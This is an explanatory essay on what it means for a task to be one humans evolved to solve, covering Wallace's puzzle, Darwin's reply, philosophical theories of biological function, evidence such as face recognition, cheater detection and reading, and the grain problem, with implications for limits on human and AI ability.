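# What counts as a task humans evolved to solve, and what follows for the limits of human and artificial intelligence

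## The question and the ideas it rests on

Arguments about the limits of human intelligence, and how far artificial intelligence (AI) might exceed them, often start from evolution. Some people hold that the human mind is specialised, good at the tasks that kept hunter-gatherers alive and poor at most others. Critics of this view point to Moon landings and particle accelerators and conclude that evolution must have produced a general intelligence. Others hold that evolution has had so long to improve people at certain tasks that machines will be able to do only slightly better at them. All of these arguments depend on knowing which tasks humans evolved to do, which is harder to determine than it seems.

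Particle physics is little more than a century old, so skill at it cannot have helped our ancestors raise more children. Yet physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. The abilities they used must have spread for other reasons, unless something is wrong with the usual account of what evolution can produce. People have disputed what those reasons were, and how to describe them, since 1869.

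### Selection and what it leaves behind

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their bearers leave more surviving offspring. Suppose that one person in a hundred carries an inherited variant, and that carriers average 1% more surviving offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, which ignores chance and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Carriers then take about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or about 23,000 years if a generation is 25 years. After five generations, about as long as particle physics has existed, their share has risen only from 1% to 1.05%. So even if a talent for physics did bring people more children, selection for it would not have had time to noticeably change the abilities people bring to physics.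 In this sense, physics is a modern task.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised reproductive success in the past. Haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it in the tissues, is an adaptation for carrying oxygen. A by-product is a trait that accompanies an adaptation but did not help it spread. Blood is red because of the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, and as far as anyone knows no ancestor gained from the colour. Both traits evolved in the loose sense that evolution explains why we have them. In the strict sense, haemoglobin evolved to carry oxygen, because that is why it spread, and not to make blood red. Much of the confusion about what humans "evolved to do" comes from switching between these two senses.

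The ancestral environment of a trait is the set of past conditions whose selection pressures shaped that trait. These conditions differ from trait to trait, and for any one trait they are a statistical composite across many lives and places, although people often picture a single place and date, usually the African savannah in the Stone Age. For example, the ability of some adults to digest milk evolved in communities that kept dairy animals, within roughly the last ten thousand years.

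### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was the first to raise the puzzle forcefully. He did so at the end of *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*, his anonymous April 1869 review of two books by the geologist Charles Lyell. Wallace observed that the brains of foraging peoples, and of prehistoric people as far as anyone then knew, were almost as large and complex as those of Europeans. Yet he thought foragers' mental needs were barely above those of many animals. He asked, "How, then, was an organ developed so far beyond the needs of its possessor?" He argued that selection could have given foragers only a brain slightly better than an ape's, but they had one only slightly inferior to that of a member of a learned society. He saw the same surplus in the hand, which he thought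 a forager could no more use fully than he could use a joiner's tools without instruction.

A year later Wallace developed the remark into a full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He started from Darwin's principle that selection produces only "relative perfection". It improves a creature just enough to survive against its competitors, and it cannot build anything now for a later use. Wallace then compared people's mental capacity with the use they made of it. He estimated capacity from skull size, which he took to be among the best indicators of mental power, and on a common scale he put apes at 10, foragers at 26 and Europeans at 32. To compare use, he turned to mathematics. He noted from Francis Galton's work on heredity that the top mathematics students at Cambridge often scored more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list.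 He thought the ratio in mathematical ability between a good mathematician and someone from a people who counted only to three or five was probably more than a thousand to one, although by his measure their brains differed by perhaps six to five.

So with training, the forager's brain could do work far beyond anything that foraging required. Wallace singled out the ideas of infinity and eternity, and the abstract notions of form and number that make geometry and arithmetic possible. He argued that these could not have helped early humans, so selection could not have favoured them.

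He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a breeder guides the evolution of wheat or dray-horses. He pointed out that someone who knew the laws of evolution but had never heard of breeders would look at a London dray-horse and scornfully deny that a mind had played any part in it. He conceded that requiring an intervening intelligence was a disadvantage of the theory, but held that the difficulties would remain even if his explanation of them was wrong.

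Much of Wallace's evidence was bad. He ranked living peoples with Europeans at the top, treated foragers as leftovers from an earlier stage, and took a short list of number words as proof that a people could not reason abstractly. He thought their hunting showed no more ingenuity or forethought than a jaguar's. Some of his skull averages came from very few specimens, as he admitted. But the puzzle rests on the opposite observation, that the brains of these peoples are nearly alike, and does not need his ranking. Before farming began, some twelve thousand years ago, everyone's ancestors foraged, and their descendants on every continent now learn algebra at school.

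### Darwin's answer

In *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*, Darwin warmly praised the rest of Wallace's review but wrote of the passage on human origins, "I differ grievously from you, & I am very sorry for it." He would have thought someone else had added those remarks if Wallace had not told him otherwise. He saw no need for an additional cause in the case of humans, but he found the subject too long for a letter.

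Darwin replied publicly in *The Descent of Man* in February 1871, disputing Wallace's estimate of how much intelligence foragers needed. He argued that foragers had invented weapons, tools and traps, built rafts and canoes to reach new islands, and discovered how to make fire, which turned stringy or poisonous roots into food. These inventions came from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so a brain a little better than an ape's would not have been enough. They had made humans the dominant animal on Earth, even in what he called their "rudest state". He also doubted Wallace's measure of how much intelligence foragers had, writing that nobody supposes the volume of a skull accurately gauges its owner's intellect.

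Darwin argued that when one member of a tribe invents a better snare or weapon, the others copy it out of self-interest. The tribe then grows, spreads and displaces its neighbours, and its larger size makes it more likely to produce other inventive people. On this account, the selection pressure for intelligence comes largely from other humans, and it continues after a group has outwitted the local predators.

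Wallace was still not persuaded in his March 1871 review, *Darwin's "The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex"*. He objected that plenty of animals survive among powerful predators without remarkable brains. The sloth, for example, survives in South America among pumas and harpy-eagles. He concluded that competition with other species could explain very little of the human advantage. The remaining explanation was competition between tribes, but that needs a large population spread over a wide area, and the evidence of the day indicated that humans had emerged in a limited region. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because Wallace himself reported that the region Darwin had in mind might have been as large as Borneo or even Australia.

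Darwin and Wallace agreed that selection favours traits only for their usefulness at the time, not for uses that come later. They disagreed about how much thinking a forager's life takes, and Darwin had the stronger case, because Wallace had hardly any evidence that foraging was easy. Darwin replied that traps and canoes require reason, but that does not by itself explain why the same reason should extend to infinity or to the geometry of curved space. He came closest to an explanation in a remark about the hand. He thought that a creature able to throw a stone with precision or chip a flint into a rude tool could, with enough practice, make almost anything that a civilised craftsman can make, as far as mechanical skill goes. If minds are like hands in this respect, which is still an open question, then mathematics is a new use of abilities that spread because of older uses, and nobody had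 to plan for it.

People still raise the puzzle. An undated online essay, *The Perplexing Human Brain*, poses it using quantum mechanics and symphonies as examples. It argues that rivalry between people drove intelligence upwards, while tool use helped supply the resources for it. This is one of several modern successors to Darwin's answer.

### Three kinds of ceiling

Wallace asked why human ability is so high, but the present dispute is mostly about the limits of ability. The phrase "human-level limit" covers at least three different claims about these limits, which some notation helps distinguish. For a given task, let H be the best that any unaided human can do, A the best that any AI system will ever do, and T the best that any agent could do with the information and time the task allows. Neither H nor A can exceed T. The headroom is the gap between T and H.

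One claim is that humans have a ceiling below what the task allows, so H is less than T. A clear case is multiplying two 100-digit numbers within a second, which no human can do in their head but an ordinary computer can do. This ceiling is a limit of human brains and doesn't apply to anything else.

A different claim puts a ceiling on AI somewhere near H, so that machines become about as good as the best people and then stall. This was false for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match in 1997, and programs kept improving until no human could expect to win a match against the best of them. The claim might still be true of some other task, but it would need an argument specific to that task or to how people build AI systems.

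The last claim is about the task itself. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so the best possible result against such a player is a draw. A child can learn to play this well, so H equals T, the headroom is zero, and greater intelligence cannot improve the result.

Establishing one of these three claims does not always establish another. If the task leaves no room above human performance, then AI cannot exceed human performance either, since A cannot be greater than T. But a ceiling on humans does not imply one for AI, as the multiplication case shows. AI could also stall near the human level on a task with a lot of headroom, for instance if a system learned only by imitating people and had no way to discover that something better was possible. That limit would come from the training method, and a different method might remove it.

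### The common form of the arguments

Stripped down, most arguments from evolution to a limit have two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans evolved to do some task, or did not evolve to do it.
2. Selection, or its absence, tells us how good the resulting performance is.
3. So there is a limit on that task, for humans, for AI or for any agent.

The argument that human intelligence is specialised uses the negative version of the first premise, that humans did not evolve to do most of the things a mind might do. Its second premise is that an ability selection never favoured will be poor or missing, and the conclusion is that humans have ceilings well below T on a great many tasks. The argument that AI has little room above humans uses the positive version, that humans did evolve to do certain things. Its second premise is that long selection pushes performance close to the best possible, and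 the conclusion is that the headroom on those tasks is small. The two second premises are different claims, and neither follows from the other. Abilities could be poor where selection never acted without being near-perfect where it did. The "relative perfection" that Wallace took from Darwin is a reason to doubt the near-perfection, because selection does not favour improvements that bring no further advantage in survival or reproduction.

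Wallace's own argument has the same form. Its premises are that foragers did not evolve to do mathematics and that selection does not supply abilities beyond present need. It follows that their descendants should be incapable of mathematics, but they can do it. Since the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false. Wallace kept both as statements about natural selection and proposed a second cause for the ability. Darwin in effect rejected the first premise as Wallace understood it, because he thought the faculties foragers needed were already powerful and broad. The same choice comes up in the recent exchange between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general.

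The second premise can be tested against evidence. Biologists can ask how close selection usually brings a trait to the best available design, and psychologists can measure how well people do on tasks with no counterpart in the past. The first premise can't be tested until "evolved task" is defined. For example, humans plainly did not evolve to prove theorems about infinite sets, but quite possibly did evolve to keep track of quantities, so whether they evolved to do mathematics depends on which task is meant. A task should count as evolved only if our ancestors' success at it is part of the reason the ability behind it spread. This excludes anything that people merely happened to be able to do in the Stone Age, but it does not determine which description of the ancestors' success is right.

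## What makes a task an evolved one

### Functions as selected effects

Most attempts to say what a trait evolved to do draw on a debate among philosophers about biological function. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. By this definition, carrying oxygen is a function of haemoglobin, but making blood red is not. The philosopher Justin Garson uses zebra stripes as an example. When biologists say that the function of the stripes is to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Deterring flies can explain the stripes because it happened in earlier generations, when stripes kept flies off zebras, which then left more striped foals.

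Wright's definition counts some effects as functions when they are not. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Later definitions exclude the leak by requiring that an item descend from earlier ones. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), by Ruth Millikan, summarised the version from her 1984 book. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items that did it, and it exists partly because they did. Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defined the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

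Functions in this sense are facts about the past. If a cosmic accident assembled a perfect duplicate of a person, the duplicate's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Millikan accepts this consequence. It also follows that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, even if it cannot pump.

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, pointed out that philosophers had been mixing up two definitions of function. On what he calls the weak theory, a trait has a function if it is hereditary and contributed to the fitness of its bearers' ancestors by producing some effect. The strong theory adds that selection must have favoured the trait over rival variants because of that effect. Suppose an inherited trait is necessary for making sperm or eggs, and by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative to it. The trait has a function on the weak theory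 but not on the strong one, because there were never rival variants for selection to act on. Buller prefers the weak theory.

If an evolved task is one at which ancestral success helped an ability to spread, the strong theory is the relevant one, but its extra condition is hard to check for mental abilities. Nobody knows, for example, how memory for places varied among early humans, or how many children people with each variant had. People usually argue that an ability would have been useful to foragers, which at most satisfies the weak theory. Some then draw conclusions that need the strong theory, such as that selection pushed the ability close to perfection. That could only have happened if better variants displaced worse ones.

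Even when we know how selection acted on a species, we can describe the task it evolved to solve in more than one way. Polar bears with warmer coats also had heavier coats, so warmth and weight spread together. Buller, following Elliott Sober, says there was selection *for* warmth but only selection *of* weight, because only warmth helped the bears survive. We can't use this distinction to decide whether selection favoured tracking antelope or inferring hidden causes from visible signs, because a forager who tracked an antelope did both. The answer depends on how broadly we describe the task.

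Some philosophers don't tie functions to history. *Rethinking Functions*, a post on The Brains Blog, defines a trait's function as its regular contribution to one of the organism's goals, such as survival, reproduction or helping others. On this account, brain tissue that recognises written words plausibly has that function in anyone whose livelihood depends on reading. This may be a good sense of the word, but arguments from evolution to limits on intelligence can't rely on it, because a trait could have such a function even if selection had never favoured it for that effect.

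### Adaptive problems and borrowed uses

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose work shaped much of modern evolutionary psychology, start from the problem rather than the trait. They define an adaptive problem as one that recurred over many generations and whose solution affected reproduction, however indirectly. Such problems include detecting predators and detoxifying poisons. Tooby and Cosmides expect the mind to remain adapted to these problems even after the problems disappear. In one of their examples, a baby in the suburbs cries when her parents leave her alone in the dark, even though there are no hyenas there.

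For a task to count as evolved, our ancestors must have faced the problem repeatedly, and an ability to solve it must have arisen and spread. Detecting microbes in drinking water meets only the first condition. Humans have always had to drink, and bad water has killed a great many of them, but nobody can taste the microbes responsible.

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection shaped for their current use and for features that are useful now, however they arose. They reserved the word for the first kind. An exaptation is a feature that organisms have put to a new use, whether selection originally shaped it for something else or it arose without direct selection. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaurs used them to fly. Gould and Vrba called the use of an adaptation its function and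 the use of an exaptation its effect.

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" does more harm than good. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins as an example. The earliest known penguins were already flightless swimmers but were less modified for swimming than later species. Selection for swimming therefore shaped modern penguins' wings, and calling those wings exaptations because earlier birds flew with them obscures this. The objection works for penguin wings because selection had millions of years to refine them for swimming. It is much weaker for uses too recent for selection to have refined, such as physics.

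The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber drew a related distinction in the 1990s. The proper domain of a mental ability is the information it has the biological function of processing, and its actual domain is everything in the surroundings that meets its input conditions. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Its proper domain is roughly flies, but its actual domain includes pellets thrown by an experimenter. Sperber observed that people fill their surroundings with things that engage one another's abilities, such as portraits and masks, which engage face recognition. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but someone who recognises a friend in a photograph hasn't. An ability can therefore work well outside its proper domain, and how well depends on whether the new inputs share the features of the old ones that the ability uses.

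### How a new task can inherit a function

In Gould and Vrba's terms, doing particle physics is an effect of the brain, not one of its functions. Millikan's theory allows a different answer, because it holds that the products of an evolved mechanism can have functions that no ancestor's products had. Roloff explains how in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, starting from Millikan's example of a chameleon. Suppose that the chameleon's colour changes serve as camouflage, although they may be partly or wholly social signals. The mechanism that rearranges its skin pigment has the function of producing whatever colour matches the thing the animal is sitting on, rather than a specific colour such as green or brown. When a chameleon sits on something of a shade that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism acquires the function of producing that shade.

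Honeybees show how a mechanism's product gets a function. A bee that finds nectar performs a dance whose form corresponds to the nectar's location, other bees fly there, and they bring the nectar home. The mechanism that produces dances has the function of bringing about all of these steps. An individual dance inherits the functions that come after it, so its derived functions are to send bees to a particular place, perhaps one that no bee has indicated before, and to bring in nectar.

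Roloff thinks concepts work similarly. Humans may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across and store information about it. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time would then form a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracies. The same would apply to a physicist's concept of the Higgs boson.

Garson objects that derived functions are a cumbersome repair to the theory and don't extend it very far. Bees can indicate new places by varying the angle and speed of their dance, but no variation will ever be about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit of the dance, not of derived functions, because a mechanism for forming concepts can have a far broader function. The reply is fair, but it assumes that humans have such a broad mechanism and that selection favoured it for its breadth. That assumption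 is close to what people dispute when they ask whether human intelligence is general.

Derived functions don't make physics an evolved task or show that people will be good at it. A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as in Millikan's example of a can opener that won't open cans. At most, a derived function explains why doing physics need not be a misuse of the brain.

### The test of age

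Nobody can observe the history that the definitions refer to, so people use indirect tests. The most useful is how old the task is, because a task too new for selection to have acted on can't be an evolved one.

The simple model in which a variant's odds grow by a fixed factor each generation also gives the time that a brand-new mutation needs to become universal. If each copy gives its carrier an advantage s, the factor is about e^s. In a population of N people, each person carries two copies of the gene. A new mutation therefore starts as one copy among 2N, with odds of about 1 to 2N. Count the variant as universal when only one copy of the old version is left, at odds of about 2N to 1. Its odds must then grow by a factor of (2N)², which takes

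T = (2/s) ln(2N) generations.

With an advantage of 1% and a population of 10,000, T is 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations, which is some 50,000 years. Physics as a mathematical and experimental science is about 400 years old, or some 15 generations. Over that time, the odds of such a variant would rise by only 16%.

Population size makes little difference, because T grows only with its logarithm. With a million people, T is still only about 2,900 generations. The advantage matters much more. Among 10,000 people, a 5% advantage would bring T down to about 400 generations. But for a variant to become universal among them in 15 generations, each copy would have to give its carrier nearly four times as many surviving children. The model also assumes that the variant survives its first few generations. With a 1% advantage, about 98% of new variants disappear by chance while still rare.

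Traits that depend on many genes can shift faster, because the relevant variants are already common and each needs to change only a little in frequency. Animal breeders estimate the change per generation by multiplying a trait's heritability (the share of its variation due to inherited differences) by how far the parents exceed the population average. If the heritability is 0.5 and parents, weighted by how many children they have, exceed the average by 0.02 standard deviations, the average rises by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, or 0.15 after 15 generations. A shift like this might make physics slightly easier for the average person, but it wouldn't create a new ability.

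### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to measure how fast selection has worked. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed genetic data from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Selection can make a genetic variant more common, but so can chance or populations migrating and mixing. To separate out selection, the researchers tested whether when people lived helped to predict how common a variant was, beyond what their genetic similarity to one another already predicted.

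They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably made a variant consistently more or less common, while earlier studies based on ancient DNA had reported at most 21. Excluding one cluster of immune genes, the median strength of selection at these places was 0.86%, close to the 1% in the calculation above. At that strength, a new variant would take about 2,300 generations to spread to everyone in a population of 10,000, and only about 400 generations have passed in the last ten thousand years. Selection can still make a variant much more common in that time. One variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease went from almost 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, with an estimated advantage of 4.4%.

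Selected variants were most concentrated in genes that affect blood, immunity and inflammation. Individually significant variants were no more common than expected among those linked to psychiatric and neurological traits. But Akbari and colleagues also combined the small effects of many variants into a score for each trait. The score that now predicts performance on intelligence tests rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. Even at the average pace of the whole period, the intelligence score would rise by only about 0.03 standard deviations in 15 generations.

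The data don't establish that selection was favouring intelligence. The scores come from associations in modern industrial societies, and for most of the period nobody went to school or took tests. The variants that raise the scores overlap heavily with variants that lower traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting largely on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. The rise in the schooling score is unlikely to be an artefact of ancestry, because it also appeared when they used associations measured in East Asian people. But the evidence was much weaker in data from families, which are better at isolating direct genetic effects. Selection in Iceland over the past century has lowered the same kind of score, so the trend isn't permanent.

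The study covers one region and a short stretch of human history, and the abilities most relevant to physics may be far older. Discover Magazine's *Ancient DNA Shows That Human Evolution Never Slowed Down* reports that the study's senior author, geneticist David Reich, considers the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but ancient DNA can't be used to study it.

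A task's age is much more useful for ruling it out as an evolved task than for ruling it in. People have probably seen animals in the clouds for as long as people have existed, but this seems very unlikely to have ever helped anyone have more children.

### Other signs of an evolved ability

Another common test is whether people in every culture can do the task. Universality makes inheritance plausible but doesn't prove it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, which requires no gene because anyone can see that the other way works worse. The test also misses abilities that evolved in only some populations, such as digesting milk as an adult.

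People also look for abilities that appear early in childhood without teaching. The psychologist David Geary based a theory of education on this in the 1990s. He divides knowledge into biologically primary and secondary kinds. Primary abilities include spoken language, a rough sense of quantity and finding one's way around. Children are disposed to acquire these, and do so largely through play, exploration and ordinary contact with other people. Secondary abilities, such as reading and algebra, are cultural inventions that children build out of primary ones, usually at school and with deliberate effort.

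Geary's division describes a real difference in how children learn and is useful for teachers, but it is a less reliable guide to what selection favoured. Stone hand axes date back more than a million and a half years, yet people who learn to make good ones today need many hours of practice and usually a teacher. Hunting is one of the clearest candidates for an evolved human task, but it also takes a long time to master. Among the Aché, a foraging people of Paraguay, hunters bring in the most meat around the age of 40, well after their physical strength has peaked. Humans may have evolved to learn some skills slowly from other people, in which case the need for teaching doesn't show that a skill is new. Nor does easy learning show that a skill is old, since small children learn to use a touchscreen with hardly any help.

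Brain imaging suggests another test. If one small area of the brain responds mainly to one kind of task, is in about the same place in everybody, and is needed for the ability, then it might have evolved for that task. But brains also specialise through practice, so a dedicated area may reflect what someone has spent years doing. An evolved ability could also depend on many areas that do other things.

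The last test is low variation between people. A complex mechanism depends on many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles them in every generation. Tooby and Cosmides argue that such a mechanism could not develop reliably unless nearly everyone carried the genes for it. The psychologist David Buss, quoted by Buller, thought that even heritable differences between people were unlikely to reflect the presence or absence of a complex mechanism. Almost everyone has five fingers on each hand, for example, but people differ in how skilful their fingers are, because mutation keeps supplying slightly better and worse versions of the many genes involved. Low variation is therefore better evidence about whether people have an ability than about how good they are at it, which matters when using variation to forecast which tasks will be hard for machines.

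### Recognising faces

Face recognition is one of the strongest candidates for an evolved task in human psychology. Monkeys recognise one another's faces and have brain areas that respond to faces, so the ability is probably older than our species. Newborns turn their heads further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described an area on the underside of the brain, usually larger on the right, that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Damage in this region can leave people unable to recognise their family by sight, although they can still recognise most objects.

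Even for face recognition, the tests give some conflicting results. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 2000 that the same area responds more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. They suggested that it handles expertise at telling similar things apart, and that faces are the category on which nearly everyone is an expert. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised macaques without letting them see any faces, and reported in 2017 that the monkeys failed to develop the usual face areas. So selection may have supplied a tendency to look at faces and a brain that specialises in whatever the animal looks at, with the face areas then developing through experience. Face recognition would still be an evolved task, because the tendency to look could have spread by making our ancestors better at recognising each other.

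People also vary widely in how well they recognize faces. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2010) tested twins' memory for faces and found that their scores correlated at 0.70 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, which suggests that most of the variation is heritable. Requiring evolved tasks to show low variation in skill would exclude face recognition, which is a good reason not to require it.

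The proper domain is also narrower than faces in general. Foragers mostly needed to recognise people they met often and in person. Matching a stranger to a small photograph is a different task, and even people who do it for a living find it hard. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

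### Detecting cheaters

The best-known attempt to demonstrate an evolved reasoning ability is Cosmides's work on cheating. She started with the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 breaks the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right.

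Cosmides reasoned that cooperation by exchange can't evolve unless people notice those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. In *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989), she gave students rules from invented cultures, so that familiarity couldn't help them. One rule was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a prized aphrodisiac and only married men had the tattoo, so an untattooed man who ate it was cheating. In another, the rule just described which men ate what. Students were asked which cards they would turn over to check whether the rule had been broken. About three-quarters chose correctly when the rule concerned cheating, compared with about a fifth when it was a description.

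She then reversed the rule, so that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava. Catching a cheater still requires checking the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos, but those are now the logically wrong cards. At least two-thirds of students chose them anyway, while hardly anyone did when the reversed rule was only a description. The students were therefore looking for cheaters, not just reasoning better about an interesting story.

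The main rival explanation is that people have a broader skill with rules about what is allowed. In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak showed that 61% of people solved a version with no particular benefit or cheater, only the rule that anyone taking action A must first satisfy precondition P. Only 19% solved a version about cards. In 1995, Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued more broadly that people check whichever cases the wording makes relevant. They got more than half of participants to solve a purely descriptive problem by drawing attention to the cases that would break the rule.

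The best evidence for Cosmides's view comes from a patient, R.M., whom Valerie Stone, Cosmides and colleagues described in 2002. R.M. had damage to both sides of his brain in regions involved in emotion and social life. He solved 70% of problems about taking precautions, such as wearing gloves for a dangerous job, but only 39% of problems about social exchange. Other people did about equally well on both. This gap would be unexpected if people used a single skill to reason about all permissions, but one patient with widespread damage is weak evidence for a mechanism dedicated to social exchange.

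These experiments can show that performance depends on content, but they don't show directly why the ability spread. Even if people reason unusually well about cheating, selection might have favoured a skill with social rules in general, of which cheating is just one application. The claim that catching cheaters was itself an evolved task also requires an argument about ancestral life.

### Learning to read

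Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, or about 200 generations, and most people couldn't read until the last two centuries. Reading therefore fails the test of age. It also fails the tests of universality and early, untaught development, and Geary counts it as a secondary ability. But it passes the test of dedicated brain tissue. Practised readers have a small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place whether they read English or Chinese. Damage to this area can leave people able to write but unable to read what they have written.

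Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues investigated where this area comes from in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). They scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal as they listened to speech and looked at written sentences, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards. Ten of the adults could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly the area responded to writing. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in better readers. Most of the differences also appeared in people who had learned as adults. The study compared different people instead of following the same ones as they learned, and it included only ten non-readers. But the people who learned as adults had, like the non-readers, mostly missed school in childhood, so early schooling can't fully explain the differences.

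Dehaene argues that reading takes over tissue that was already good at distinguishing small shapes and well connected to language areas. In Gould and Vrba's terms, this is an exaptation. In Sperber's terms, written words belong to the actual domain of an older visual ability but not to its proper domain. On Millikan's theory, the acquired skill could have a derived function, if the mechanism that produced it has the function of learning to identify whatever shapes matter in a person's surroundings. On all three descriptions, no ancestor's success at reading explains why the tissue exists.

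People become very good at reading after a few years of practice. Skilled readers recognise a familiar word in a fraction of a second and can hardly stop themselves from doing so. An ability that selection never favoured can therefore be fast, accurate and effortless, which counts against the assumption that people must do modern tasks badly. But people invented writing and could change it to suit their eyes and brains. Mark Changizi and colleagues found in 2006 that strokes in the world's scripts meet in ways that resemble how edges meet in natural scenes. Nobody could change subatomic particles to make them easier to understand, so reading is probably a more favourable case than particle physics.

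## Why the answer depends on how broadly a task is described

We can describe a forager's success in spearing an antelope as throwing a spear, hitting a moving target or predicting where an animal will be a second later. If such successes helped an ability to spread, we still have to choose among these descriptions to say what the ability evolved to do. Particle physics doesn't involve throwing spears, but it does involve predicting where moving things will go. So whether it resembles anything humans evolved to do depends on how broadly we describe the task.

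### One problem or many

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths named this difficulty the grain problem in their 1999 textbook *Sex and Death*. Their main example was choosing a mate. This could be a single adaptive problem or several, such as finding someone who is likely to have children and who would be a good parent. The first of these could itself be several problems, because it involves judging youth, health and status. *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* (Atkinson and Wheeler, 2003) argues that if no level of description explains more than the others, then picking one as the level at which selection acted is arbitrary.

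Lists of adaptive problems often mix broad tasks with narrow ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* includes both remembering where edible plants grow and acquiring a language, which itself involves learning sounds, words and grammar. It can also be unclear whether two activities pose different problems or the same one. Irwin Silverman and Marion Eals proposed that men and women differ in spatial skills because hunting and gathering pose different spatial problems. Sterelny (1995) questioned whether they do, since early hunting may have been mostly trapping small animals and scavenging from large carcasses. Finding a snare again may be much the same problem as finding a berry bush again.

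One way to decide how broadly to describe a task is to look at the mechanisms in the mind. If a single mechanism guides everything people do when choosing a mate, then mate choice is one problem. Sterelny and Griffiths pointed out that this reverses the usual explanation, in which the problem explains why the mechanism exists. Here the mechanism explains why we think of mate choice as one problem.

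Atkinson and Wheeler accept the reversal because they think an explanation can be properly Darwinian even if we need to know the trait to identify the problem. They object instead that the parts of an organism nest inside one another, just as problems do. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, they ask whether the unit that evolved is the leg, the foot or a single toe. The same question applies to the brain. An area that responds to faces contains cells that respond more selectively, and it also belongs to a larger system for recognising people. Looking at the brain therefore means choosing a grain for its parts instead of for the problems they solve.

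Atkinson and Wheeler still think researchers can make progress by working in both directions, starting either from a problem our ancestors faced and looking for a mechanism that solves it, or from a known brain structure and asking which problem it might have evolved to solve. But in *The Grain of Domains* (2004), they concluded that Darwinian logic doesn't require the innate mind to consist entirely, or even mostly, of specialised mechanisms.

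How broadly we describe a task matters because two descriptions can fit every ancestral case and still lead to different predictions about new ones. "Reading animal tracks" and "inferring hidden causes from visible signs" both describe what a tracker did. We have reason to expect people to be good at interpreting a particle detector if selection favoured causal inference in general, but not if it favoured only the reading of tracks.

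### What the frog is snapping at

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this problem for decades. A frog snaps at both flies and pellets, and they ask whether its visual mechanism evolved to detect flies, food or small dark moving things. In a pond where nearly everything small, dark and moving is an edible fly, all three descriptions fit almost everything the frog catches. But snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the mechanism is for detecting flies or food, and not if it is for detecting small dark moving things.

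The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought selection could not settle the matter. In *Against Darwinism*, he points out that if all the Xs in a place are Ys, selecting a mechanism that catches Xs also selects one that catches Ys. The usual reply uses Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of hearts, which spread because they pump blood and not because they thump.

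This reply solves the problem of the thumping but not that of the frog. Frogs got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so the detecting and the eating both caused their success. Neander gives an example with a longer chain of causes. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then reach higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, stays healthier and has more young. Each step helped the gene to spread, so selection was *for* all of them.

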